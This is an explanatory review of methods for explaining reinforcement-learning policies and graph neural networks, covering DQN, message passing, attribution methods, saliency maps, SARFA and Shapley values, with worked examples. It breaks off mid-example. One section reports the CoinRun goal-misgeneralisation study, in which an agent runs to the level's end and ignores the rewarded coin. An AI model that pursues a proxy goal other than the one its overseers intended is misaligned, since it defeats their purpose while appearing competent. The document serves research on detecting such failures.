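# Explaining reinforcement-learning policies and graph neural networks

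## What are reinforcement-learning policies and graph neural networks, and what counts as explaining them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule that picks an action based on what the agent observes. Policies are now usually neural networks. A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a set of things and the connections between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. It is hard to tell why a policy or a GNN produced a given output, because both compute with large numbers of learned weights that a reader can't interpret individually, and most tools for explaining such networks come from work on classifiers, models that map one input of fixed size to one label.

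### Policies, returns and action values

At each time step $t$, the agent is in some state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a numerical reward $r_t$, and moves to a new state. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run of the agent. Often the agent receives only part of the state, called an observation. For example, a single frame of a video game shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving.

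The agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of all rewards from now on, and not just the next reward. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_{t+i}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$ to the present return. The action value $Q$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards:

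$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

It is an average because the environment, and sometimes the policy too, has an element of chance.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to estimate these values for seven Atari games. The input to their deep Q-network (DQN) is the last four screen frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and the output is one number for each available action. During training the agent usually takes the action with the highest number and sometimes a random one, so that it goes on trying things. It stores every step (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory. The training program draws random batches from this memory, computes a target for each stored step,

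$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta)$$

and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to shrink the squared error $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$. Suppose the network's output for "left" is 2, the move earned a reward of 1, and the highest output in the next state is 3. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$, and the weights shift so that the estimate rises from 2 towards 3.7.

The targets come from the network itself, so they change as it learns, whereas a classifier's labels are fixed before training starts. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual form of the algorithm, in which a separate target network supplies the values for $y$ and keeps them steadier. Even the 2013 version beat earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

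Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly, often using a second network, the critic, to estimate values. Explaining such an agent's output therefore means explaining probabilities, rather than the estimated return that a DQN outputs for each action. A high probability does not indicate how much reward the action should bring.

### Message passing on graphs

A graph consists of nodes and edges, which join pairs of nodes. Each node has a list of numbers called its features, and edges may have features too. In a molecule, the node features might record each atom's element, and the edge features might record the type of bond.

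Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight existing models fit a single scheme. Every node $v$ holds a state $h_v$, which at the start is simply its features. In one layer, each neighbour $w$ sends a message to $v$, the layer adds the messages up, and $v$ gets a new state:

$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw}), \qquad h_v' = U(h_v, m_v)$$

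Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours, $e_{vw}$ stands for the features of the edge, and training determines the functions $M$ and $U$.

Suppose a node has state $h_v = 2$ and three neighbours with states 1, 3 and 5. If each message is the neighbour's state, the messages add up to $m_v = 9$. If the update is $h_v' = 0.5\,h_v + 0.2\,m_v$, the new state is $1 + 1.8 = 2.8$. In a real network the states are vectors, learned matrices replace 0.5 and 0.2, and a nonlinear function follows, but the steps are the same. All nodes update at once. In the second layer the neighbours' states already contain information from their own neighbours, so after $k$ layers a node's state depends on everything up to $k$ edges away.

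The best-known architectures differ mainly in how they weight the messages, and the same four numbers show the difference.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) comes from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. It multiplies the state of neighbour $w$ by $1/\sqrt{d_v d_w}$, where $d$ is a node's number of edges plus one, because every node also sends a message to itself. If our node and its neighbours all have three edges, every weight is $1/4$ and the result is $(2+1+3+5)/4 = 2.75$. If the third neighbour had fifteen edges instead, its weight would drop to $1/\sqrt{4 \times 16} = 1/8$ and the result to about 2.13. Highly connected neighbours count for less. (A learned matrix and a nonlinear function then follow.)

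For the graph isomorphism network (GIN), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, chose a plain sum:

$$h_v' = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big)$$

MLP is a small ordinary neural network, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed or learned number. With $\epsilon = 0$, the sum in the example is 11. Xu and colleagues, who treat the GCN as a simple mean, use a sum because averages lose information. If a node and all its neighbours have value 2, the average is 2 whether there is one neighbour or three, while the sums are 4 and 8. They proved that a network of the GIN type can tell apart any two graphs that the Weisfeiler-Lehman test can, and that no network of this message-passing kind can do better. The test is a classic procedure that repeatedly relabels nodes according to their neighbours' labels. The difference between summing and averaging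 also matters for explanation, because if a layer only averages, the number of identical neighbours cannot be the reason for its output, even if that reason sounds sensible.

The graph attention network (GAT) learns its weights. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, compute a score for each neighbour, and for the node itself, from the two states involved, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

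$$\alpha_{vw} = \frac{\exp(e_{vw})}{\sum_{k} \exp(e_{vk})}, \qquad e_{vw} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf{a}^{\top}[\mathbf{W}h_v \,\|\, \mathbf{W}h_w]\big)$$

Here $e_{vw}$ is the score, not an edge feature as before, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{W}$ are learned, and $\|$ joins two vectors end to end. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1.95 give weights of about 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and if the last belongs to the neighbour with state 5, the weighted sum is about 4.1. The weights of a GAT change with the states, unlike those of a GCN, which depend only on the wiring of the graph. Veličković and colleagues suggested that the attention weights might help people interpret the model. This is more a suggestion than a finding, since a weight of 0.7 in one layer does not establish that this neighbour decided the final output.

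Standard GCNs and GINs also ignore edge features, as *Investigating Graph Neural Networks and Classical Feature-Extraction Techniques* (2024) points out for chemical bonds. Their predictions can depend on a bond's type only if the node features reveal it.

A GNN can make predictions at three levels. In node prediction, the model labels each node based on its final state. The usual test case is Cora, a citation network of 2,708 documents, where the model uses the words in each document to assign it to one of seven classes. In edge prediction, the model scores a pair of nodes, for instance to predict whether a link exists between them. In graph prediction, an extra step called the readout pools all node states into one vector, regardless of the order of the nodes. Gilmer and colleagues used graph prediction to estimate 13 quantum-mechanical properties of small organic molecules.

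### How researchers explain a classifier

The most common kind of explanation is an attribution, a score for each part of the input that measures how much that part contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map, also called a saliency map. Let $f(x)$ be the output being explained, such as the score for the class "cat", and let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the input features.

The gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, measures how fast the output changes when feature $i$ changes a little. Input×Gradient multiplies this by the feature's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$, which for a linear model is the coefficient times the value. Both methods can give no credit to a feature that strongly affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from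 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods give $x$ no credit, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image, and collects the gradients along the straight line from one to the other:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

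In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is $1/2$. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points; *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) gives the formula. Sundararajan and colleagues say this takes 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

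Perturbation methods need no gradients. They remove or alter a part of the input and record the change, $a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$, where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without part $i$. The weakness is that parts interact, and removing them one at a time misses this. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, deal with interaction by averaging a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features could be added:

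$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $f(S)$ is the output when only those in $S$ are present. The number of subsets doubles with every feature and exceeds a million at 20 features, so Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, estimate Shapley values from a limited number of subsets, for example by weighted linear regression. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) covers this approach and several faster methods for particular kinds of model. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so $f(S)$ also requires a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent. Lundberg and Lee average the output over the values that the missing features might have taken.

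A simple function shows how much the methods can differ. Let $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. The output rises from 0 to 1, and the methods assign credit as follows.

| Method | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Removing one feature at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

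Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller number all along the path and so determines the minimum. Shapley values split the credit because neither feature can raise the minimum without the other. The methods disagree even though each has been proved to be the only one in its class that satisfies certain reasonable conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective". The two methods seem to measure slightly different things, and the question "how much did this feature contribute?" seems too imprecise to have a single answer.

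### What counts as a good explanation

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computes, and plausible if it matches what people expect the reason to be. The two are easy to confuse. One way to grade an attribution method for images is to have people draw a box around the object and measure how much of the attribution falls inside. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the surroundings may matter as well. For their picture of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also highlights the leaf. If the network does use the leaf, the attribution is faithful but scores lower for including it, because the box measures plausibility.

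Researchers can test an explanation's faithfulness by altering the pixels it scores highest and measuring how far the output drops. But the altered image may be out of distribution (unlike anything in the training data), and the output may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical test that separated this effect from a faulty explanation or a misbehaving model, so they argued from axioms instead. For policies, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes user studies of whether people find an explanation clear, as well as tests of how much worse the agent performs once researchers remove the features or states that the explanation marks as critical. A good result in a user study is not evidence of how the explanation would do on the performance test.

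All the attribution methods in the table are post-hoc, meaning they explain a finished model from outside. The alternative is a model that shows what its output is based on, such as a policy written as a short decision tree, or a self-explaining GNN, which selects part of the graph and predicts from that part. According to *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), post-hoc methods may pick out features that merely correlate with the task, while making a model self-explaining often reduces its accuracy.

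Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as a saliency map for one frame of a game, and may not apply to the next frame. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. It might use a surrogate, which is a simpler, readable model trained to imitate the policy, or identify the patterns that influence a GNN's output across a dataset.

Surveys classify explanation methods in different ways. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found no agreed taxonomy for explaining policies. Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. Qing and colleagues sort them by agent model, reward, state and task, and Cheng and colleagues by feature, state, dataset and model. For graph networks, the 2023 survey first separates factual methods,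 which look for the part of the input that most influences a prediction, from counterfactual methods, which look for the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction.

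## Why are they harder to explain than a supervised classifier?

A supervised classifier's label depends only on its input and weights. A reinforcement-learning agent's action depends on future rewards, which may not be visible anywhere on the screen. A GNN's input does contain the reason for its output, but that reason is often a combination of edges, which is hard to search for and interpret. The literature describes several other difficulties, some of which also apply to classifiers.

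### No correct action, and rewards that come later

Supervised learning starts from examples with known answers, which reinforcement learning lacks, as Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL is short for explainable reinforcement learning). Researchers have therefore mostly tested whether an explanation helps people predict the agent's next action. Towers and colleagues object that training optimises the return (the cumulative reward), not the next action as such.

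The missing labels seem to matter less for the explanation itself, which needs no label because it can be faithful to a wrong decision as well as to a right one. Labels do help people find the mistakes that most need explaining, and for policies it is often unclear what counts as a mistake. In Cart-Pole, a standard exercise, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin and colleagues, 2021) shows a small decision tree for this task that treats left and right differently, and notes that many other policies would also be reasonable. Someone who asks why the agent pushed left may be looking for a reason that the task doesn't provide, because pushing right might have worked just as well.

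Delayed reward is a more serious problem. Suppose an agent can move right and earn 5 now, or move left and earn 10 three steps from now, and there are no other rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9,

$$Q(\text{right}) = 5, \qquad Q(\text{left}) = 0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$$

so the agent goes left. Nothing in the current image shows why. The 10 may be off screen, and the discount factor is a setting in the training program. With a factor of 0.7, left would be worth only 3.43, and an agent trained on the same game would go right from the same frame. (The switch comes at about 0.79.)

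A saliency map of this frame could mark the pixels that raise the score for "left", but it couldn't show that they matter because of a reward three steps later. The action value doesn't show this either, since a steady reward of 0.729 at every step, forever, is also worth $0.729 / (1 - 0.9) = 7.29$. To find out which rewards the agent is pursuing, one has to split the sum back into the rewards expected at each step, a problem that doesn't arise with ordinary classifiers.

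### Data that the agent collects, and memory

A classifier's predictions don't change its training images, but a reinforcement-learning agent's actions determine what data it collects. If the agent always turns left at a junction, it stops seeing what lies to the right. An explanation method that learns from recorded runs also lacks data on what the agent didn't see. Cheng and colleagues note that such methods depend heavily on the quality of the recordings and have trouble measuring the importance of "unseen states". A changed action also changes every later observation, so a small error in explaining one step can lead to a large error in explaining the whole run.

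Memory makes an agent's actions harder to explain when the agent sees only part of the state. Saulières lists recurrent networks as a common choice for such settings. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. For example, an agent might enter a corridor where a sign at the entrance shows which way to turn at the far end. The frame at the junction looks the same whatever the sign showed, so no attribution over that frame can reveal the reason for the turn.

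Recurrent text classifiers share this difficulty because they also have a hidden state, and researchers can trace their output back to any earlier word. They could trace an agent's action back to earlier frames in the same way, although a run may contain thousands of them. Many agents have no such memory. The DQN that Mnih and colleagues trained receives only the last four frames as input. The agent in the next experiment receives one frame and has no memory, and researchers still found it hard to say what it was doing.

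### The goal an agent learns: CoinRun

An agent can learn a goal other than the one its reward specifies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10. Training covered 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach.

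The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Every successful run in training had fitted both "get the coin" and "go right", so those runs alone gave no grounds for choosing between the two explanations.

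Attribution didn't settle the question either. Langosco and colleagues took the gradient of the critic's estimate of future reward with respect to the pixels. The resulting maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but the researchers concluded that the coin might still matter somewhat.

Across 950 images, the critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. In levels altered so that the agent could walk through the end wall, it reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, although the critic's estimate peaked just in front of it. The policy had apparently learned to go right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, so using the critic to infer the policy's goal would have given the wrong answer.

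Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal test for whether behaviour has a goal at all. It compares two accounts of a trajectory $\tau$, one in which the agent pursues some reward function $R$ and one in which it follows some fixed rule $d$ from observations to actions:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ give the prior plausibility of each reward function or rule. Goal misgeneralisation means the agent earns little reward in the new setting while $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. The researchers tried this test on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that headed for the goal's old position, and 0.07 to paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. In complex environments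 the sums quickly become too large to compute, so the test is more useful for clarifying the concept than for examining a real agent.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so its collection rate alone could easily suggest that it had partly learned to seek coins. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* tentatively attributes the gap to the standard agent's better avoidance of monsters and lava, since that agent ran straight past coins.

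Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. But both changes require someone to suspect that the coin and the end of the level are confounded, which is easy in a game this simple and much harder in a task with hundreds of correlated features.

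### What is different about graphs

Methods for explaining GNNs are recent. *GNNExplainer* (2019), an early one, reports that none existed at the time. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan et al., 2020) surveyed the field and listed reasons why methods made for images work poorly on graphs.

One reason is that edges are discrete. A program can darken a pixel slightly and measure the effect, but an edge is either present or absent. Graph software stores edges in an adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each connected pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. *Classification of hierarchical text using geometric deep learning* (2021) calls this matrix non-differentiable and gives that as a reason why gradient methods don't transfer easily. This is true of the data but not quite of the network, because the message-passing formula accepts fractions. In the earlier message-passing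 example, the node's new state was 2.8. It falls to 2.3 if the message from the neighbour with state 5 counts half, and to 1.8 without that message. But no molecule has half a bond in this sense, so it is hard to know what the middle value means for real molecules.

Nodes also have no fixed order or number. Varying size alone is no great obstacle, since sentences vary in length too. The lack of order is harder to handle. A researcher can average heat maps over a set of portraits because the pixels near the centre usually show a face, but node 7 in one molecule doesn't correspond to node 7 in another. Symmetry can also make an explanation arbitrary. In a plain ring of six identical carbon atoms, a GNN computes the same state for all six, so there is no basis for an explanation that picks out only three.

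According to *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey* (2022), feature visualisation, a popular way to show what an image network responds to, cannot be applied to graphs because they are hard to draw. That seems too strong, since *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) mentions methods that present a typical structure for each class, which is much the same idea.

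Edges act jointly, and this is probably the hardest part. Any set of edges could be the reason for a prediction, and a graph with 20 edges has

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

subsets. At a thousand network evaluations per second, trying them all takes about 17 minutes. With 30 edges there are over a billion subsets, and the same search takes more than 12 days. Limiting the search to sets of exactly five edges brings the 20-edge case down to 15,504, but only someone who already knows the size of the answer can do that.

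Graphs are harder to explain than images, even though most molecules have far fewer bonds than an image has pixels. Neighbouring pixels usually belong together, so a program can treat a patch of them as one part. But removing one bond from a ring turns it into a chain, which may be a different kind of molecule, and scores for single edges can't show that the ring matters as a whole. *Graph Learning* (2025) points out that stacking layers makes this worse. If every node has ten neighbours and no paths overlap, each node's output after three layers depends on 910 other nodes.

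Graph explanations are also hard for people to judge. Most of us can tell at a glance whether a highlighted patch of an image is a cat's ear. But according to the 2022 survey of trustworthy GNNs, users find it hard to see what two graphs have in common, and reading a graph explanation often takes domain knowledge. One response is to write the explanation as textual rules, as *GnnXemplar* (2025) does.

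*From Text to Graph* (2025) argues instead that graphs are easier to explain than text. According to the paper, a GNN is easier to trace than a fully connected network because it combines information only between neighbours, provided that the nodes and relations stand for concepts people understand. The disagreement seems to depend on that condition. A chemist may recognise a group of atoms immediately, while a subgraph of anonymous accounts in a social network may mean nothing to anyone.

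### Removing parts, and knowing the true reason

Policies and GNNs share two problems with image classifiers, often in a worse form. One is that an input with a part removed may be out of distribution. If a program paints over the ball in a video game, the agent may act oddly because the frame is strange, and the odd action then leads to more strange frames. If a program deletes a bond, it may leave an atom with an impossible number of bonds. (Deleting an edge from a graph also differs from silencing its message, since in a GCN deletion changes the weights of the other messages.)

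Researchers also rarely know the true reason for an output, so they have nothing to compare an explanation with. A dataset's labels don't help much, because a network can reach the right label for an unexpected reason.

In both cases researchers have tools that people who study photographs usually lack. They can use a simulator to change the environment itself rather than edit an image of it. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and opened the wall, the agent still faced a valid, playable level. Researchers can also rerun an agent from any saved state. Cheng and colleagues describe methods that reset the simulator to the moments an explanation marks as critical and resume training there.

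Researchers can even choose the goal. Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life quickly. They therefore knew what each agent was after, assuming it pursued what it was rewarded for. CoinRun is a reason for caution about that assumption, but it is more reasonable here because these agents stayed in the game they had trained on. Simulators help least in medicine, where researchers cannot rerun a patient's treatment.

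For graphs, researchers can build datasets in which they know what distinguishes the classes. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) includes a dataset of random networks, some with a small grid attached. The random part is of the same kind in both classes, so only the grid, or part of it, can distinguish them. But a GNN might recognise the grid by one corner. An explanation that showed only that corner would then be faithful but would score badly against the full grid.

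A second dataset in the same study is trickier. Graphs in one class contain either a grid or a "house" (another small pattern), and graphs in the other class contain both. When a graph has only a grid, part of the reason for its class is that the house is missing, which a subgraph can't show.

### What researchers list as unsolved

Rudin and colleagues put interpretable reinforcement learning last among ten "grand challenges" for models that people can understand directly. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) reprints the list. Four of the challenges concern readable models: sparse logical models such as decision trees, scoring systems, generalised additive models (sums of curves, one for each input) and reasoning from similar cases. Two concern neural networks whose units stand for separate concepts, learned with or without concept labels. The other three are reducing data to few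 dimensions for display, building in physical or causal knowledge, and describing the "Rashomon set" of all models that do about equally well.

Rudin and colleagues put reinforcement learning on the list because actions have long-term consequences, states and actions depend on each other, and the agent must explore to get its data. They also had medical uses in mind, such as choosing insulin doses for diabetes and treating sepsis. They knew of no general method for deep reinforcement learning that performed well and made the agent's actions or intent transparent. They consider post-hoc explanations often incorrect or incomplete, and want policies that are readable from the start.

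They leave three questions open: which constraints would give a policy that is both readable and accurate, when such a policy exists at all, and whether one can simplify the states. The second question is awkward for their general principle that one usually doesn't have to choose between interpretability and accuracy, because the rule-based policy they discuss did somewhat worse than the neural networks it was meant to explain. They suggest that the method of approximation may be to blame, or that no short set of rules does the job well, but nobody had a simple test to tell which.

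More recent surveys still report large gaps. In 2025 Cheng and colleagues asked for explanations at the level of strategy, because users now have to work out the plan themselves from many marked frames. They also wanted explanations for developers to give more detail about the network's internals, in a form that helps to fix a policy. Qing and colleagues had found no agreed definition of explainable reinforcement learning and no standard way to evaluate it. Saulières, writing in 2026 about papers up to 2024, still found no unified way to compare methods. Of the 238 papers that Saulières counted as clearly within the field, 55 compared their explanations with those of another method, and 55 included a user study.

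The same review found 176 works that explain whole policies, 90 that explain single actions, and only 13 that explain a sequence of steps. Yet a policy differs from a classifier mainly because its actions have consequences that unfold over many steps. Saulières suspects that the field took its focus on whole policies and single actions from work on classifiers, which explains either the whole model or one decision.

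## Which parts of what the agent sees drive its next action?

Researchers usually explain why a policy chose an action in a given state by attributing the choice to parts of the current observation. They either alter part of the observation and rerun the policy, or use Shapley values to average each part's effect over many combinations of hidden parts. Both methods need some adapting because a policy outputs scores for several actions at once and its actions affect later rewards.

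### Blurring a patch and rerunning the policy

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) studied agents with an actor, which gives the action probabilities, and a critic, which estimates the return. Gradient maps of such agents were hard to read, partly because following a gradient can lead to images that never occur in the game. The researchers instead blurred a small region of the screen and measured how much the output changed.

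The program first makes a blurred copy $A(I_t)$ of the current frame $I_t$. It then mixes the two using a mask $M(i,j)$, a soft spot that is strongest at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades outwards:

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Suppose a pixel of the ball has brightness 1 in the original frame and 0.2 in the blurred copy. If the mask is 0.5 at that pixel, the new brightness is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. This smears the ball without removing it, which Greydanus and colleagues interpret as making the policy less certain about where the ball is. Covering the ball with a grey square would add edges and a colour that the game never shows.

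The program then runs the network on the altered frame, with all earlier frames left as they were. It compares the logits $\pi_u$, the raw scores that a softmax turns into action probabilities:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\|^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to now, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the last frame blurred at $(i,j)$. If the logits for three actions go from $(2, 0, 1)$ to $(1, 0, 3)$, the score is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0 + 4) = 2.5$. The researchers scored every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs of the network for an 80-by-80-pixel frame, and enlarged the grid of scores into a heat map. Replacing the logits with the critic's estimate gives a second map, for the predicted return.

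In Pong, the agent often won with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. Just before this shot, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a memorised series of moves. That may be right, but these agents have a recurrent memory and the method blurs only the latest frame, so an agent that remembered the ball's path from earlier frames could produce the same map.

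The method did pass one test. The researchers added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random hint pixels, so they had to use the rest of the screen. Nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly distinguished them in all three games. This is good evidence that the method can find a strong cue in a known place, but weaker evidence that it can find cues that overlap with the rest of the game, as the coin and the wall did in CoinRun.

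The maps also helped with debugging. Some half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to track the emptied corridors and ignore the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

### Keeping only what matters for the chosen action

The score above adds up changes over all actions, so it goes up if blurring a patch raises every logit by 1, even though the softmax probabilities stay the same. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) proposed a score called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) in *Explain Your Move* to deal with this kind of problem. It works on action values, and the features can be pixels or chess pieces.

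Let $\hat{a}$ be the chosen action, $s$ the original state and $s'$ the state with one feature removed. SARFA first turns the action values into relative ones and measures how far the chosen action falls:

$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$$

It then leaves out the chosen action, applies a softmax to the remaining ones, and measures how much their relative values have shifted. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A large shift means that the feature matters for other actions too, so it lowers the score:

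$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

$S$ is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, which is low if either of them is low.

In one of the paper's chess positions, White moves a bishop and traps two black pieces, and the trap works only because of a white knight. To use invented numbers, suppose this move has value 3 and the two other legal moves each have value 1. Then $P(s,\hat{a}) = e^3/(e^3 + 2e) = 0.787$. Without the knight, all three moves have value 1, so $P$ falls to 0.333 and $\Delta p = 0.454$. The other two moves remain equal to each other, so $D_{KL} = 0$ and $K = 1$. The knight's score is $2 \times 0.454 / 1.454 = 0.62$.

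The table compares the knight with two other pieces. It also gives the drop in the chosen move's value, which an earlier method by Iyer and colleagues uses as its score, and the score that the squared-change formula would give if these values were logits.

| Piece removed | New values (chosen move first) | Drop in chosen move | Squared-change score | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
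| Knight | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Queen | 1, −1, −1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Black pawn | 3, 3, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Losing the queen is bad for White whatever the move, so the queen doesn't explain this particular move. SARFA gives the queen a score of zero, while the squared-change formula ranks it highest. The pawn's case is less clear. Removing the pawn makes a different move attractive without changing the chosen move's value, so Puri and colleagues want the pawn's score to be low. But a better alternative also reduces the chosen move's relative value, and with only two alternatives that are initially equal, $K$ cannot fall below 0.59. The correction should work better in real chess, where there are usually dozens of legal moves.

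To test the method, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the pieces that mattered in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA's scores matched the majority view better than those of the two earlier methods, with an area under the curve of 0.92 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Chess players also solved more puzzles with its maps than without them. Both tests measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Most of the chess experiments used Stockfish, which searches through possible moves and wasn't trained by reinforcement learning. SARFA still works on Stockfish because perturbation methods need only a program's outputs, which is one of their strengths.

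Puri and colleagues list three limits of SARFA. It cannot show that an empty square matters, because the square has nothing on it to remove. Removing a feature can create an impossible state, such as Pong without a paddle. SARFA can also miss combinations of features, because it removes features one at a time.

### Shapley values: action, performance and prediction

Shapley values take combinations of features into account, but for a policy it isn't obvious which output to divide among the features. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, which extends their 2023 conference paper, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish three possibilities: the probability of an action, the return the agent achieves, and a prediction of that return.

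In one example, a self-driving car passes two junctions. Each has a road sign with a direction and a distance: "right, 10 miles" at the first and "left, 2 miles" at the second. The car follows the signs. Each move subtracts 1 from the return and reaching the destination adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have led to the destination by an equally long route, but a wrong turn at the second ends the trip.

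For the action, the question is how much each feature raises the probability of turning right at the first junction. Either feature is enough to identify the junction, so with one or both known the probability is 1. With neither known it is 0.5, because the car turns right at one of its two junctions. There are two orders in which the features can become known, so the direction gets

$$\phi_{\text{direction}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.25$$

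and the distance gets the same.

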